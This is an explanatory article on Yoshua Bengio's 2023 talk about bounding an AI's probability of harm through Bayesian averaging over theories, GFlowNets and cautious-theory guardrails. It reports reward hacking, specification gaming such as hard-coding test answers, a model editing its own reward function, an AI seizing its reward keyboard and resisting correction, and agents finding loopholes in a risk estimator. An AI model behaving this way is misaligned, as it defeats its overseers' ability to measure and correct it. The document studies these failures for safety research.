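# Yoshua Bengio's talk "Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment" (FAR.AI Alignment Workshop, 2023)

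## The talk and the problem it set out to solve

*Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023) is a keynote talk by Yoshua Bengio about how to keep very capable AI systems from causing harm. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the research institute Mila, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In the talk, he proposed that an AI estimate the probability that an action will cause harm before taking it, and refuse to act if that probability is too high. The estimate should draw on every explanation of the world that fits the AI's data, rather than just one. "Alignment" in the title means getting an AI system to do what people actually want.

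Bengio gave the talk in New Orleans on 10 December 2023, at a two-day workshop that the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI held just before the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to FAR.AI's report, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024), 149 people attended. Bengio gave a related lecture, *Obtaining Safety Guarantees to avoid AI Catastrophic Risks* (2024), at the University of Vienna on 7 May 2024.

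### Governance and defensive AI

Bengio planned to give about a third of his time to governance, because solving alignment would still leave a political problem. An AI that reliably obeys its operators is dangerous if the operators want something terrible. His main worry was what he called a single point of failure. If one country or company has the most powerful AI in the world, then one corrupt president, one ambitious chief executive or one engineering mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody else has the means to respond. He also thought that giving the technology to everyone would not solve the problem, because a developer who has released a model openly cannot patch it or take it back when somebody later finds a dangerous use for it.

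So he wanted something in between, which he had set out three months earlier in an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Several democracies would set up a network of frontier AI labs, funded mostly with public money, under an umbrella organisation linked to a body such as the United Nations. The labs would share their results only with each other. If one of them lost control of a system, or came under the control of a new dictatorship, the others would have AI of about the same strength. In the essay Bengio wants the labs to be nonprofits independent of any government, but in the talk he said that a democratic process should govern them heavily, "which means governments".

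Audience members pressed Bengio on who decides which labs may build frontier AI. His answer was democracy, which he described as a process that can take many forms. They also asked why countries that do not value democracy would take part. He described two levels of cooperation. Democracies would share a good deal of research among themselves, and a wider circle including China and Russia would accept mutual oversight of the kind that exists for nuclear weapons. He offered this only as a sketch and did not claim that the oversight would be perfect.

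The most important part of the governance argument for the rest of the talk is about defence. Bengio expects regulation and treaties not to stop everyone, and he thinks some people would deliberately build a superhuman AI to replace humanity. In the essay he imagines millions of coordinated computer viruses overwhelming human defenders, and concludes that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves will need help that is smarter too. But a defensive AI has to act in the world, quickly and with a lot of power. If its makers have not solved alignment, they may have built the kind of dangerous AI they wanted to defend against.

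### Why a stronger optimiser can be a worse one

Much of the worry comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. People can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they care about, so they use an approximation, often one that a neural network has learned from human feedback. Bengio showed two curves, the true reward and the estimated one, which look close if one checks a random sample of situations. But an optimiser searches for the highest estimate, which can easily be where the estimate is badly wrong and the result is "too good to be true". More computing power makes the search more thorough. Bengio compared the optimiser to an attacker looking for the one weak point in a defence.

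Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. They show that leaving the difficult parts out of the reward usually fails to produce such a proxy.

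Bengio gave the example of an AI that people reward by pressing a "+1" key on a keyboard. A capable enough AI might take over the keyboard and press the key itself. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the keyboard back, because its reward would fall. He admitted that the example was something of a cartoon. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the underlying argument more carefully in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They study an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If a reward arrives whenever people are satisfied, then "satisfy people" and "make the reward arrive" fit all the observations equally well, and no further observation of that kind can refute the second reading.

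Two people in the audience thought he had the problem wrong, for different reasons.

One was a questioner he addressed as Anca, presumably Anca Dragan, who was on the workshop's programme. Her objection rested on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, but the robot does not initially know that function and has to learn it from the human's behaviour. She said that such a robot would treat a press of the "+1" key as evidence about what the person wants. Taking over the keyboard would destroy its only source of evidence, so the robot would have no incentive to do it.

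Bengio had just praised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) for keeping a whole distribution over possible rewards instead of betting on one. He answered that Michael Cohen had an argument that even an agent of this kind could settle on the wrong hypothesis, and that things might be more complicated than they seemed. The reply is thin, but it does touch on the real disagreement, which is whether designers can permanently build in the assumption that a key press is only ever a message about something else. At the end of the session, somebody asked again why his proposal would resist reward hacking when CIRL would not. Bengio said he was uncomfortable with modelling a reward function directly. He would rather have an AI learn the causes behind what people say they want, including psychology and social norms, since that knowledge should transfer better between people and between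 societies. He was also closer to the questioners than the first exchange suggested, since he said that CIRL and Stuart Russell's book had inspired his whole approach and that the open question was mostly how to do it efficiently.

The other objection was that reinforcement learning does not produce systems that try to maximise reward. When asked how likely it was to do so, Bengio said that it probably did not happen at present and that he could not speak for the methods of the next few years. The questioner argued that Cohen's theorems assume an agent that already optimises a sum of rewards, and that they prove nothing without that assumption. Bengio replied that having something to maximise was "the whole point of maximizing", and the two agreed to continue in private.

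Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had made the case at length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He described reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computation came just before it. If people reward a robot for putting trash in a can, they strengthen its habits of recognising and picking up trash, but the robot need not care about the reward button. Turner also argued that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce an agent that seeks it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly do not pursue genetic fitness as a goal.

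Turner returned to the subject in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models had begun to cheat on their tasks. There he criticised Bengio for holding that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. Turner describes the models' behaviour as specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to complete the task, such as writing the expected answers to a test into the program. He says that tampering with the reward itself is much rarer, and cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now finds direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already learned about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

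Turner's objection seriously weakens the keyboard story as a prediction, but I do not think it affects the two curves. In specification gaming, a system exploits the gap between what people asked for and what they meant. A commenter on Turner's post argued similarly that, outside a few special situations, a model that games its task causes about as much trouble as one that pursues reward for its own sake.

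### An AI that only explains

If the danger comes from AI systems that act, one option is not to build them. Bengio called this simple but incomplete. He had in mind a "pure scientist", an AI whose only job is to come up with good theories for the data it has. He distinguished it from an oracle, which answers any question put to it. He compared it to a theoretical physicist, who does no experiments and may be bad at everyday questions but can find a theory that explains old results better than anyone has before. Such an AI could help people who work on disease or climate.

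In his blog post *AI Scientists*, which he published in May 2023 and later revised, Bengio says he thinks this is the safest kind of AI because it has no goal and makes no plans. A system that answers questions is a step closer to an agent, because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal and then carry out the answer.

The pure scientist falls short because of the governance argument. Defending against a hostile AI will probably require an agent that can respond in real time, which a machine that writes theories cannot do. In 2023, Bengio therefore needed a way to let an AI act and still quantify the danger. He later gave non-agentic AI a bigger role, as a guardrail for agents, for example in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025).

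### Two theories and two doors

The obstacle is that standard training tends to settle on one theory. A theory, written τ here (θ in Bengio's slides), is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, and it assigns probabilities to observations. The data D are everything the AI has observed so far. Maximum likelihood training, the usual method, adjusts a network until it gives the data the highest probability it can. Many different networks may do this equally well, but the method only requires finding one of them.

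More data does not always help. Suppose that two quantities rise and fall together. The first may cause the second, or the second may cause the first, and both theories can predict exactly the same observations. They differ in what they predict will happen when somebody changes one of the quantities. An experiment would settle the question, but many experiments are impossible, since nobody can, for example, move the sun. An AI that has picked the wrong theory will therefore not notice its mistake. It can be confidently wrong, which is much more serious in a machine about to do something irreversible than in a chatbot. In the *Journal of Democracy* essay, Bengio likens dictators to systems trained by maximum likelihood because both consider only one interpretation of reality.

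Bengio's example in the talk was a robot in front of two doors. Everything it has seen so far is compatible with two equally likely theories.

| | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| "Left is deadly" | People die | Cake |
| "Left is cake" | Cake | Nothing happens |

Suppose the robot picks one theory at random. Half the time it picks "left is deadly" and goes right, which is harmless whichever theory is true. The other half of the time it picks "left is cake" and goes left, estimating the risk of death at zero. In half of those cases the other theory is true, and people die. The overall chance of death is therefore ½ × ½, or 25%.

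If the robot keeps both theories in mind, going left has a 50% probability of killing people, while going right kills nobody under either theory. It should therefore go right. It may miss out on some cake, but it can be safe without finding out which theory is correct.

### The rule

Bayesian probability is the standard way to do this with more than two theories. Each theory starts with a prior, P(τ), the probability it has before the AI sees any data. Simpler theories usually get more. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a follow-up post from February 2024, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of the theory when one writes it out in some formal language. With L in bits, a theory that is two bits longer starts with a quarter of the weight. The data then change the weights. The posterior, P(τ | D), is the probability of a theory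 given the data, and by Bayes' theorem it is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gives to the data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

So the longer theory can become as probable as the shorter one if it gives the data four times the probability. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the AI observes. An audience member asked how Bengio would avoid ruling out the truth in this way. He answered that one should not limit the size of the theories. If they are computer programs, for instance, programs of every length should be allowed, with different weights. He accepted that the priors would have to be explicit, unlike the ones hidden in the design of today's networks.

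To answer a question, the AI asks every theory and averages the answers, weighting each by its posterior. This is marginalisation. Let H be a yes-or-no event, with H = 1 meaning that the action causes harm. For an action a in a context x, the probability of harm is

P(H = 1 | x, a, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, a, τ)

where the sum runs over all theories τ. The talk's rule is to reject the action if this probability exceeds a threshold that people have chosen. At the two doors, any threshold below 50% rules out the left door and permits the right one.

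People still have to define harm. In the 2024 post, Bengio advises against having them label examples of it, because a neural network could fit the examples too closely and fail to learn the concept. He suggests describing the kind of harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process, and having the AI weigh all the plausible interpretations as it weighs theories about anything else.

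Bengio called the rule "a very simple kind of quantitative guarantee", a generous description in December 2023. The guarantee holds only if the AI can compute the rule's number, and outside toy examples the sum has far too many terms. He planned to train neural networks to approximate it, but an approximation can be wrong. He presented no proved bound on harm, and said there was "still a lot of math to do" to turn the approximation's errors into safety bounds.

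## Estimating the posterior with neural networks, and why more computing power should help

For any single theory, both factors in Bayes' theorem are easy to compute. Computing the probability of the data under that theory takes one pass through the data, and training can process the data in small random batches, as Bengio told an audience member who asked where the numbers would come from.

The problem is hard because there are so many possible theories. Suppose a theory is just a causal graph, a diagram without loops in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) listed all 29,281 possible graphs over five variables and described making such a list as infeasible for more than five.

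An AI has to sample theories from the posterior, drawing each one with a probability equal to its posterior probability. It also has to marginalise over the theories, because the probability of harm is an average over all of them. Both computations are intractable in general.

The traditional tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The computer starts from some theory and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new theory is more probable, and sometimes even if it is less probable. In the long run, it visits each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, so an average over the visited theories approximates the full sum. But this can take a very long time. If the probable theories form separate clusters with improbable ones in between, small changes rarely cross the gap, a problem statisticians call slow mixing. *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training*,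 a 2026 paper on the problem, notes that a chain may explore one cluster thoroughly and hardly ever move to another. In the two-door example, a chain stuck among theories in which the left door leads to cake would make the left door look safe, however many samples it took.

### Guessing theories from a pattern

Bengio's solution was to learn from the positions of the clusters, which he called modes. His slide showed three regions of high probability, arranged like three corners of a rectangle. Most people would expect a fourth at the empty corner. A neural network that had learned the pattern would predict one there too, without having to reach it through a series of small steps.

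This is amortised inference. MCMC has to repeat its computation for every question, while an amortised method trains a network in advance that can then produce a sample in one quick pass. Bengio said that if the modes have no pattern, the network has nothing to generalise from and does no better than MCMC. He said only that the pattern "hopefully exists".

The same trick can help with the averaging. If a computer visits only 1% of the modes, its average over them may be badly wrong. One can instead train a second network to answer questions directly. The computer repeatedly samples a theory, works out that theory's answer and adjusts the network to predict it. Over many samples, the best prediction is the average over theories, so there is no need to compute the sum explicitly.

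An audience member said that prior-fitted networks already worked like this, and Bengio agreed. To train one, a computer repeatedly draws a random theory from the prior, uses it to generate an artificial dataset, and has the network predict a hidden part of that dataset. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the network would recover the exact Bayesian prediction if it had enough capacity and were successfully optimised on unlimited datasets.

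Another questioner said that some researchers at MIT did not think amortised inference would work, since a network might learn to infer the layout of a scene from images and then be given sounds. Bengio replied that the training data would have to include sounds, and that current large models already handled several kinds of input. He expected a network that captures causes to generalise even better. For inputs it could not handle, it should answer "I don't know", which he called the real core of the talk.

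That last point assumes part of what the questioner doubted. An exact posterior spreads probability over many theories when the data don't clearly favor one, but a trained approximation may not do this on unfamiliar input. It may then be confidently wrong in the situations where a guardrail matters most.

### One equation for the sampler and the sum

Bengio's group had been working on one such method, the generative flow network (GFlowNet), for about two and a half years. It generates objects with probability proportional to a positive score.

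Let x be a question, y a theory and R(x,y) the score, which one can compute for any given pair. The aim is to find the sum S(x) = Σ R(x,y) over all y, and a sampler π(y|x) = R(x,y) / S(x). Multiplying the second equation by S(x) gives a condition with no sum in it:

π(y|x) · S(x) = R(x,y) for all x and y.

Now suppose that two networks, π̂ and Ŝ, satisfy this condition everywhere. Add up both sides over y. The probabilities π̂(y|x) add up to 1, so the left side becomes Ŝ(x), and the right side is the sum of the scores. Ŝ is therefore the correct sum, and dividing by it shows that π̂ is the correct sampler. Training reduces the squared difference of the logarithms,

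[log π̂(y|x) + log Ŝ(x) − log R(x,y)]²,

on one pair at a time.

If three theories, A, B and C, have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the sum is 10 and the correct probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares these with the output of a faulty network that gives C almost no probability and estimates the sum as 9.

| Theory | R | Correct π | π × 10 | Faulty π̂ | π̂ × 9 | Squared log error of faulty network |
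|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.666 | 5.994 | 0.000001 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.333 | 2.997 | 0.000001 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 22.2 |

If R is set to the prior times the probability of the data under the theory, then by Bayes' theorem the sampler draws theories from the posterior. To calculate the probability of harm, one can multiply each theory's score by its probability of harm, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the original scores. If only C predicts harm, and does so with certainty, the probability is 10%. The faulty network would estimate 0.1% and, with a threshold of 1%, would allow the action.

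The faulty network is almost perfect on A and B. If it trained only on its own draws, it would draw C about once in a thousand times. But the condition has to hold for every pair, so the training examples can come from any distribution that gives every pair some chance. Bengio's group used a tempered version of the current sampler, which flattens its probabilities. For example, taking their square roots and rescaling raises C's chance from 0.1% to about 2.2%. Standard variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, often have to train on their own draws and may never draw C.

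Real theories are too complicated to generate all at once, so a GFlowNet builds them in steps. To build a causal graph, it starts with no arrows and adds one at a time until the network outputs a stop action. As Deleu and colleagues point out, k arrows can be added in k! different orders, all of which lead to the same graph. The "flow" in the name refers to probability, pictured as a fluid that runs from the empty graph through the partial ones. The flow into each partial graph must equal the flow out, and the amount that ends at each finished graph must match its score.

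### Does more computing power bring more safety?

A more thorough search makes reward hacking worse. Bengio hoped for the opposite, "a sort of guarantee that more compute equals more safety". This hope depends on four premises.

The derivation above proves that zero loss recovers the posterior, but real training stops short of zero. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound for small losses. The distance between the network's distribution and the correct one is at most a constant times the square root of the loss multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is large if training rarely visits the places where the network is wrong. If training never visits them, the factor is infinite and the bound is useless. For the faulty network in the table, training on its own draws would give an average squared error of only about 0.02, but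 the coverage factor is 500.

*More computing power lowers the loss.* Hu and colleagues prove that after T training steps the expected loss is at most proportional to ε² + 1/T. Longer training shrinks 1/T, while ε depends on what the network can represent. ε is zero for a model that stores separate numbers for every step of every construction, but such a model would be about as infeasible to build as the full list of theories. A larger network might reduce ε. The proof also assumes good coverage and well-behaved training, and Hu and colleagues say both assumptions need further verification for neural networks.

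In practice, learned samplers often lose modes. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *No Trick, No Treat*, tried a way to train them with less computation and got severe mode collapse, producing only a few of the modes. Nearly all the successful samplers they examined avoided this by using the slope of the target distribution to steer their samples. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) cites evidence that samplers can collapse even when their training objectives look good. The mechanism of collapse resembles the trouble with C. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) gives the example of a simulated magnet whose spins should usually point all up or all down. An existing method collapsed into one of these two states, then reinforced it by training on its own samples.

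These samplers work on physical systems rather than theories of the world, but the remedies should carry over, and they require computing power. One is to start from a flattened target and sharpen it gradually. This robustly prevents collapse if the stages are fine enough and the network trains to convergence at each one, according to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026). Another is for the network to propose samples and an MCMC step to accept or reject them. In *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025), trained networks on their own gave two modes the wrong shares of probability, and adding this step recovered the right ones. So computing power helps when it is used for exploration and checking, but more training on the network's own samples can simply concentrate more probability on A and B.

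*The prior includes an adequate theory.* More computing power cannot fix a prior that leaves out the truth. It will only find the best average of wrong theories more precisely. When the audience asked where good priors would come from, Bengio said that one can compare priors by how well they predict held-out data. That test is reasonable for everyday questions but is much less informative about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because held-out data contains no examples of it.

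The designers' choice of prior matters a great deal in TabPFN, a family of prior-fitted networks for tables of data, because the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty are closely linked to that prior, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which draws on more than 6,000 training runs, treats the prior as something to scale alongside model size and computing power.

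However much computing power is available, a good estimate of the risk also depends on data that contain evidence of the hazard. In August 2024, Bengio wrote in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that his approach requires "only" unlimited computing power, and not unlimited data, to converge. This is true of convergence to the posterior given the available data. But in the two-door example, even an infinitely fast computer would put the risk on the left at 50%, and the robot would need some evidence about what is behind the door to do better. If the data contain no evidence about a hazard, its probability relative to rival hypotheses stays roughly what it was in the prior. And if the data are consistently false, even the exact posterior can give a high probability to a false conclusion, which is why Bengio explicitly assumed in February 2024 that the data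 are genuine.

More data can make the computation harder. Deleu and colleagues found their network harder to train as the dataset grew, because the posterior became so sharply peaked that adding one arrow to a graph could change its score enormously.

### Missing modes and the human standard

The February post ranks the network's possible errors by severity. Slightly wrong probabilities are fairly harmless, since more training can correct them and the training error gives an idea of how far off they are. Treating a bad theory as plausible mostly makes the network too cautious, and this mistake tends to be caught because the network will draw the theory, which can then be checked against the data. The serious danger is a missing mode, a plausible theory like C to which the network gives almost no probability. The network hardly ever draws that theory, so nothing prompts a correction.

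Exploration makes the network less likely to miss modes, but it cannot cover an exponentially large space. Bengio therefore proposed a weaker guarantee, that the AI should be no worse than any human. Developers would make sure that the network covers every theory people have written down that is consistent with the data. If the AI then approved an action, "no human would find that particular action outrageously dangerous".

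The post suggests that human theories would be easy to keep, because a published theory can be described briefly by citing the paper, and the prior would favour short descriptions. The AI would need to translate theories between natural language and its own formal language with little error, which is a large research problem in itself. Bengio also notes that the same network would both suggest actions and check them, so a theory missing from the check would also be missing from the planning. That should make it hard for the AI to deliberately exploit a danger that its check overlooks. The argument does not apply to a guardrail for a separate agent, and in the August 2024 post Bengio asks how to make sure that such an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

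Bengio said that even with this fallback, an approved action could still be very dangerous, but humans would not have seen the danger coming either. That standard is reasonable for an AI that does roughly what people do, but poor for a superhuman AI, whose most worrying actions may be ones that no human has a theory about. Covering a human theory may also not be enough, since other theories can outweigh it in the average.

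### How far the method has scaled

In the talk, Bengio described his group's experiments as fairly small compared with building a full world model. In the main one, on causal graphs, Deleu and colleagues set R to the prior times the likelihood and trained a GFlowNet on 100 data points about five variables. They repeated this for 20 different true graphs, and the network's probabilities for features such as individual arrows closely matched the exact ones.

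They then tested the method on graphs with 20 and 50 variables, where no exact answer was available. It was competitive with the alternatives, but at 50 variables its results varied more, partly because the network underfitted. They also used measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, including some from experiments that had disturbed the cells. On this data, they scored each method on how well it ranked the true arrows above the false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The GFlowNet scored 0.700 and MCMC 0.665, while an earlier exact calculation had reached 0.816. A follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), used a single GFlowNet to infer both the graph and the strengths of its connections.

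Bengio told a questioner that scientists write papers, each a small piece of theory that others can test separately, and that a GFlowNet could generate pieces of about that size. He did not plan to scale this up to a single theory of everything.

Researchers have since applied GFlowNets to molecules, evolutionary trees, scheduling-type optimisation problems and language models, among other uses listed in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026). The largest GFlowNet-style training run among the recent results is in *GFlowRL* (2026). Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter language model to produce solutions to mathematics problems in proportion to their reward, instead of concentrating on the one with the highest reward. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 81.29 to 83.35 in 30 training steps, while a standard reward-maximising method reached 82.40 in 100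 steps.

The result supports the sampler more than the estimate of the sum. An earlier method of this type had trained a small extra network to estimate the sum, the Ŝ of the talk. When Liu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random noise in a smaller model, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The extra network also made training unstable, so they dropped it and estimated the sum from each batch of sampled solutions. They attribute the problem to the short training, since the large pretrained model needs only small changes but the extra network has to learn everything from scratch. The difficulty also arises outside language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) calls the sum a significant obstacle in large problems, because a common GFlowNet objective trains inefficiently until the estimate is accurate. Another limitation is that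 Liu and colleagues sample solutions to exercises, with a reward for a correct answer, rather than theories about the world with a posterior.

A larger example, *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2026), estimates a posterior over causal graphs with variational inference instead of a GFlowNet. Gu and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 genes in about 31,000 cells treated with growth factors. It recovered 33% to 38% of the known links between growth factors and genes, against 20% for random graphs of the same density. On simulated graphs with 100 variables and nonlinear effects, its F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every true arrow and no false ones, ranged from 0.21 to 0.64. Its probabilities matched the true frequencies better than those of rival Bayesian methods, but Gu and colleagues tested this only on graphs of 16 variables.

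Averaging over theories without listing them now works on much larger problems. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) is a prior-fitted network that handles tables with a million training rows on a single graphics processor. On tables of up to that size, with up to 200 feature columns, it beats conventional decision-tree methods tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs trained it entirely on artificial tables, so the theories it averages over are recipes for generating tables. A guardrail would need a similar generator for theories about how an action might kill people, which is much harder to write.

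## Bounding the probability of harm when the true theory is unknown

Near the end of the talk, Bengio pointed out that his rule can fail because it averages over theories, and the correct theory may be "alone in its gang" in predicting a disaster. If the other theories have most of the posterior probability, the average probability of harm stays low and the AI goes ahead. Computing the posterior more accurately does not necessarily help, because even the exact average can be far below the true risk.

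Suppose that the data leave three theories standing.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.102. Because this is below the threshold of 0.15, the AI would take the action, but if C is true, the action would cause harm nine times out of ten.

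The average is about the same for a modest risk that all the theories predict and a grave risk that only one predicts, so lowering the threshold would not separate them. A threshold of 0.05 would block this action, but it would also block one that carries a 10% risk under every theory, which people may have decided to accept.

In his February 2024 post, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. The correct theory should be among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts harm, the action is safe. His test multiplied each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then compared each product with a threshold. Averaging over the theories adds these products together, and no single product can exceed their sum, so his test is stricter than averaging only if its threshold is lower.

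Six months later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, separated the two steps, first using the posterior to decide which theories to take seriously and then taking the probability of harm from a cautious theory among them. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates amounts to a vote, and the right member can be outvoted. But the most worried member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's. Real theories are not equally credible, so the difficulty is deciding which ones to include.

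### Independent data

In the simpler case, every observation comes from the same fixed distribution and does not depend on earlier ones. Let τ* be the true theory, and let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Proposition 3.3 says that after enough observations,

P(H = 1 | x, a, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, a, τ̃, D).

In the table, τ̃ is C, so the estimate is 0.9 and the AI refuses.

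The proof relies on a classical theorem that, with enough independent data, the true theory has the highest posterior. If another theory has a larger product of posterior and probability of harm, its probability of harm must therefore be higher than the true theory's.

The proposition's weakness is that it holds only after enough observations, and the number is not specified. By then the true theory is already the most probable one, so the AI could take the exact risk from that theory. Caution would be more useful earlier, before the guarantee applies. Suppose A assigned harm a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.01. Its product would be 0.12, more than C's 0.09, so A would become the cautious theory. The estimate would be 20%, which is lower than even the plain average of 21.6%, and far too low if C is true.

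The true theory must also have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an AI that considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. Finally, the theories must predict different observations. A robot that never opens the left door breaks this condition, because its data will never distinguish "left is deadly" from "left is cake".

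### Changing data

An AI that acts in the world changes the data it receives, so the observations are not independent. For this case, the paper drops the assumption of independence and allows different theories to make the same predictions. The true theory may never become the most probable one, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior.

To see why, suppose a coin is fair and an AI gives equal priors to "fair" and "always heads". One divided by the posterior of the true theory starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior falls to 1/3 and this number rises to 3. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 1 and the number falls to 1. The two results are equally likely, so the expected value is still 2.

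Bengio and colleagues prove that this number never rises in expectation, whatever the theories and the data. They compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, an investor could buy the stock, plan to sell after the rise, and expect a profit. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior. In the coin example, such a fall would take five heads in a row, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

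The AI can therefore keep a set of theories that probably includes the true one. It lists the theories from most to least probable as τ₁, τ₂ and so on. The theory τₙ belongs to the set if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that people choose. A smaller α lets in more theories. Proposition 4.5 says that if α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

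P(H = 1 | x, a, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, a, τ, D) of any theory τ in the set,

at every moment and for every action. The rest of the proof is short. The true theory's posterior probably stays above α, and the sum in brackets can never exceed 1, so the true theory is in the set. The highest probability of harm in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's.

In the table, A is always in the set. B qualifies if 0.3 ≥ α × 0.9, and C if 0.1 ≥ α × 1. At α = 0.05, all three qualify, the highest probability of harm is 0.9, and the AI rejects the action. At α = 0.2, C no longer qualifies, the highest probability falls to 0.02, and the AI accepts the action, although the plain average is five times higher.

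Whether either value of α guarantees the bound depends on the prior of the true theory. If the three theories started with equal priors, α = 0.05 would guarantee the bound with about 85% probability, and α = 0.2 with only about 40%. A 95% guarantee would need an α below 1/60. If C is true and started with a prior of 0.04, α = 0.05 guarantees nothing, even though the rule happens to reject the action.

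The paper's Proposition 4.3 also gives a weaker bound that doesn't require building the set. This bound is the largest product divided by δ × P(τ*). In the example, with equal priors and δ = 0.05, it equals 5.4, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms" and receives a random reward. Each of the 10 arms had its own combination of 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible vectors counted as a theory, and all theories had equal priors.

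If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. This was meant to imitate cases where maximising what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, but ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

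The paper compares four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with different thresholds for the estimated probability of harm. One guardrail "cheats" by using the true theory.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging at higher thresholds |
| Average over theories | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating at higher thresholds |
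| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few | Low, since it rejects almost everything |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the total risk below 10%, each action's risk would have to be about 0.4% or less.

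The cautious rule did not clearly beat averaging, but the test favored averaging. The experiment drew the hidden vector uniformly at random and gave the agent a uniform prior, so the prior was exactly right and the average was correct in the long run. An outweighed theory is a greater worry when the prior may be badly wrong, which this experiment did not test. The results also depend on the limit. In their first version, Bengio and colleagues used the best arm's actual average reward in each episode, and the agent then died only slightly more often with the averaging guardrail than with the cheating one.

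They also checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true 50% risk of explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

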